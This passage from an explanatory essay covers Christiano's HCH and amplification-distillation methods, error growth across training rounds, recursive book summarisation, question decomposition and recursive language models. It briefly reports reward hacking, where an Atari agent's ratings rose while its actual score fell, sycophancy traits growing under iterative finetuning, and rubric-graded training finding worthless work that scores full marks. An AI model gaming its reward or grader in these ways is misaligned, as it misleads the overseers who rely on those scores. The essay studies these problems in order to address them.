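This argument doesn't show that an unlimited tree would give bad answers. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if it fails in even one consistent scenario, however unlikely. They also require the method to use only slightly more resources than training the model without it. They gave up hope that a tree within that limit would always know as much as the system it oversees. But they still want to convince themselves that a team of people, or a tree,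 could work out what the model knows if given enough time.

### Where the authors stand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano did this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's picture of the world and a person's. Christiano has not rejected using AI assistants to help people judge other AI systems. In a discussion in December 2022, he outlined a plan in which assistants help people evaluate a sample of a planning system's decisions. He said his own research was about cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the assistant doesn't use in its answers.

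In 2018, Yudkowsky judged overall that Christiano's scheme could not produce a powerful, aligned AI system unless somebody already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Yudkowsky has not become more hopeful since, as the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. The book is about advanced AI in general, so it is not direct evidence of what he now thinks of HCH. Joe Carlsmith disputes one of the book's central arguments in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*.

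Wei Dai still questions how far people can rely on human judgement, for example in his objections to Irving's 2025 proposal. Christiano's hope that good intentions can correct themselves is also still disputed, and LessWrong writers were still responding to *Corrigibility* in summer 2026.

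## Whether training can bring a system close to the idealised tree

Developers can't run HCH, so in practice they will use a trained model that resembles it to some degree. How closely depends on what they train the model to do and on what happens to its mistakes over many rounds of training.

### Three training targets

Christiano contrasts a model that predicts HCH with one he calls HCHᴾ, where P is a prediction algorithm. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The right answer can differ between the two. Suppose Hugh has to multiply 351 by 5019 and asks a model for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019. The correct total is 1,761,669. If the model's second answer is 100 too high and Hugh trusts it, he will say 1,761,769. This wrong total is the correct prediction for HCHᴾ, because it is what Hugh says after consulting the model. A model that predicts HCH should instead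 give 1,761,669, assuming Hugh himself multiplies correctly.

Predicting HCH is the better target, but developers have no examples of its answers to train on. They can, however, record what Hugh says after consulting the current model. Christiano concludes that HCHᴾ will generally make worse predictions but is easier to build. Harth describes HCHᴾ as the limit of repeated amplification and distillation, so reaching it exactly would take infinitely many rounds.

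Another option is to train for Hugh's approval. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learner A looks for the answer that Hugh would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. Unlike a predictor, which can only give answers that Hugh might give with help, a system that maximises his approval can return a proof or a design that he would never have thought of, as long as he recognises its quality. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable as its learning algorithm, and that HCHᴾ probably could not. But a search for high ratings can also turn up bad answers that Hugh overrates, and training to imitate Hugh doesn't reward finding those.

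### From one round to many

One of the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 shows how a round works. A fixed rule moves 64 items around, and the question is where a given item will be after up to 63 steps. To find where an item will be after 12 steps, the person asks the model where it will be after 6, then where an item starting from there will be after 6 more. If the model can already handle 7 steps, the person can handle 15 by asking it two 7-step questions and looking up the remaining step directly. This is the amplification half of the round. In the distillation half, the model trains on these questions and answers until it can answer 15-step questions by itself. The next two rounds take it to 31 and 63 steps.

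In practice, Christiano and colleagues ran both halves in parallel. They also trained a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person did not have to work on every training question. Imitation errors can therefore arise both when this second model imitates the person and when the main model learns to imitate the combined answers.

Let eₙ be the share of questions that the model gets wrong after n rounds. Suppose that each mistake leads on average to g mistakes in the next round, and that imitation adds new mistakes at a rate of δ. As long as errors are rare,

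eₙ₊₁ = g eₙ + δ.

If Hugh relies on two subanswers and never notices a wrong one, g is 2. With a δ of 0.1 per cent, the error rate then reaches about 3 per cent after five rounds and more than half after ten. If g is 1, the error rate reaches only 1 per cent after ten rounds. If g is 0.5, it settles at δ/(1 − g), or 0.2 per cent. A model that starts with an error rate of 5 per cent will see it fall towards that level.

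If Hugh relies on k subanswers, and catches and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, then g = k(1 − r). To keep errors from growing, he has to catch and repair more than two thirds of the wrong subanswers when he relies on three, or more than nine tenths when he relies on ten. Voting on the subanswers would make this easier if their errors were independent.

Leike and colleagues, who left open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next, suggested that developers might dampen them, for instance by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If errors stay bounded and reward modelling produces aligned agents, they argued, then one could show by induction that the whole series is aligned. In the formula above, the induction works for any error limit E that satisfies

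gE + δ ≤ E.

This requires g to be below 1 and E to be low enough to be safe. The value of g may also change, because each agent in the series has a broader task than the last.

Optimisation can also turn a small error into a large one within a single stage. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent was trained against a reward model that no longer received human feedback. The reward model's ratings kept rising while the agent's actual game score fell sharply. People can correct loopholes like this by continuing to give feedback, if they notice them.

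Recent evidence on repeated imitation is mildly encouraging. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When every generation started from the original model, traits mostly faded or held steady, in some cases for 20 rounds. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from free-form documents.

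Traits grew much more reliably when each model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and training continued from the predecessor instead of starting afresh. This fits the worry that systems trained for approval will drift further than those trained to imitate. However, the training always favoured the newer answers, whereas Hugh could object to a trait he disliked. The experiments also didn't include splitting questions or correcting mistakes, so the results are only relevant to distillation.

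### Five puzzles with ready-made splits

In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, and it always received correct answers to the simplest ones. Christiano and colleagues compared models trained by amplification with models trained directly on the right answers. The amplified models learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question. Direct supervision required tens of millions of right answers from outside, while amplification required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the puzzle.

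The researchers could also see errors pass from level to level in the puzzle with 64 items. With the model's help, the program was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on questions one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers. The model was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. The method still worked, but the conditions were favourable because the splits were correct and training kept returning to the easier questions.

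The trained model does not have to reason like the tree. Christiano and colleagues considered this an advantage, since treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than dividing it up. But a model that reasons differently can match the tree's answers in training and then give different answers to unfamiliar questions. The model also cannot help with subquestions unlike those it has trained on, so developers have to anticipate what the person will ask.

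Researchers still train models to do without help what they can do with it. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees a short description of the better of two options in an engineering task. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning without that description. This is meant to teach judgement, because a model trained only on the choices tends to memorise them. Unlike a tree of subquestions, though, the description gives the teacher the answer before it starts reasoning, so the student may learn how to justify a choice rather than how to make one.

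### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a similar method on a task people care about, with people as judges. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The language model GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. GPT-3 learned from summaries that people wrote and from their choices between pairs of its own. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

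To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 per cent a 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but human summaries were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

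Whole-book summaries also received much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because they accumulated mistakes from every level. People judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it, and above the lowest level that text was other summaries. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. Anyone judging the next summary up would have taken the proposal as fact, and might have given a lower rating to a summary that left it out. Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to judge summaries against the book itself, with the lower summaries only as an aid, but GPT-3 could read just 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words.

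Training on the upper levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and their joint summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on the entire tree. The last model trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the text being summarised was less coherent. Mistakes lower in the tree may therefore spoil the summaries above them and also make people's judgements of those summaries less reliable.

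The researchers left out the last step of Christiano's method, training a single model to summarise a book directly. Models can now read a typical book in one go. Its 200 passages, at about 600 tokens each, come to 120,000 tokens, which is below the 272,000-token limit that *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives for GPT-5. The paper also finds that the quality of GPT-5's answers falls steeply as the text gets longer, so dividing the work can still be worthwhile.

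### Subquestions in separate contexts

An AI system that splits a question may produce a list of subquestions that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model related to Claude 1.3. The model either reasoned step by step, wrote and answered subquestions in a single text, or answered each subquestion separately without seeing the original question.

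| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone planted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The second row suggests that the model relied more on its subquestions than on its step-by-step reasoning, since mistakes in the subquestions were more likely to change the answer. The third row shows the value of answering subquestions separately. Under ordinary conditions, this lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. When the user suggested a wrong answer, however, it was the most accurate of the three methods, at about 73 per cent compared with 65 for step-by-step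 reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a single model and had no direct way to see its real reasoning.

### Models that split their own work

More recent work uses separate contexts mainly to extend what models can do. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study models that can call themselves on a subtask and get back only the answer. They prove that such a model can carry out about 2ˢ steps of computation while reading only on the order of s tokens at a time, as long as the question fits. A model that keeps all its reasoning in one text would need about 2ˢ tokens. The theorem is another proof that ways to split the task exist, and the calls may have to be nested exponentially deep.

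Yang and colleagues also used a program to supply the splits. They trained small models to work out whether a player can force a win on a 4 × 4 Go board, using an exact solver's reasoning as examples. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the recursive model reproduced the solver's full reasoning 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for a model that reasoned in a single text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also compares ways of training such models.

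Zhang and colleagues let the model choose how to split the input. The model receives only the input's length, a short excerpt and a name that it can use in code to refer to the whole input. This name works like a pointer in strong HCH. The model then writes a program that cuts up the text and calls the model on the pieces. The table shows scores out of 100 on two tests that require a model to use nearly every line of a long text, or nearly every pair of lines. At depth 1 the pieces go to an ordinary model, and at greater depths the models that receive the pieces can split them again.

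| | No splitting | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, every line | 44.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, every pair | 0.1 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, every line | 36.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, every pair | 0.1 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Deeper trees helped GPT-5 but mostly hurt Qwen3-Coder on these tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to errors in the code Qwen3-Coder writes, because each additional level gives it more chances to make one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats the experiments with two other models, reports redundant calls and runaway costs.

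Finding a good way to split a problem can also still be the hard part. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent directly and 50.6 per cent when it could split them. But on the mathematics problems in the set, splitting reduced its success from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent. With hints about how to split the problems, it solved 32.0 per cent of the mathematics problems and 65.6 per cent of the whole set. Newer models may need fewer hints.

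Models can learn to split questions better from few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 selected runs by a much larger one, and the small model's scores on unrelated tests rose by a median of 28 per cent. Christiano and colleagues had also trained a model by imitation in 2018, but they intended it to learn how a person splits questions. In Zhang and colleagues' work, one AI system learns from another, and no person's judgement defines a good answer.

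### Training on results

Ought places machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those where people supervise each step of a process they can understand to those where developers reward only the final result and leave the steps to the system. Systems near the second end have become very capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long the tasks that a model completes about half the time would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which nobody had to cut into ten-minute pieces.

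Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a training signal on tasks beyond human scale, one of which was to let AI systems perform new tasks. This is now a weaker reason to split questions between people, at least where somebody can check the result. Training on results can even teach a model to do the splitting itself. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained only on whether its final answers were correct learned to split texts of 64,000 tokens, and could then handle texts of a million tokens. The pieces suit a model's memory, and nothing in the training requires them to make sense to a person.

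The other reason was to specify what people want, so that a system does not learn to exploit a poor substitute for it. This reason is as strong as before, because many results cannot be checked reliably. Even a correct result can come from bad reasoning. In the Go experiment, the model that reasoned in a single text named the right winner for 96.9 per cent of familiar kinds of position, but it gave a valid proof for only 81.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues could measure the difference because a program can check every move on a small board, but no such program exists for a literature review or a transit plan.

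Developers can still split the grading of such work with a rubric, a list of small checks that each earn points. A single grading error matters less when points are added up than under the weakest-link rule. If a rubric has 20 checks and the grader gets each one wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently, a paper that deserves 17 points will score above one that deserves 12 in more than 99 per cent of comparisons.

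This only holds while errors are random. If one worthless paper in 200 happens to earn full marks, a system that tries a thousand worthless papers has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Training on the scores amounts to such a search, and it will also exploit anything the list leaves out.

The book project offers a little evidence on detailed grading. Wu and colleagues asked people to rate summaries for accuracy, coverage, coherence, abstraction and overall quality, and to mark the exact words that were wrong. Training the reward model on these marked mistakes first did not improve it, though they called the attempt very exploratory and remained excited about the idea. They still trained mainly on people's choices of the better of two summaries.
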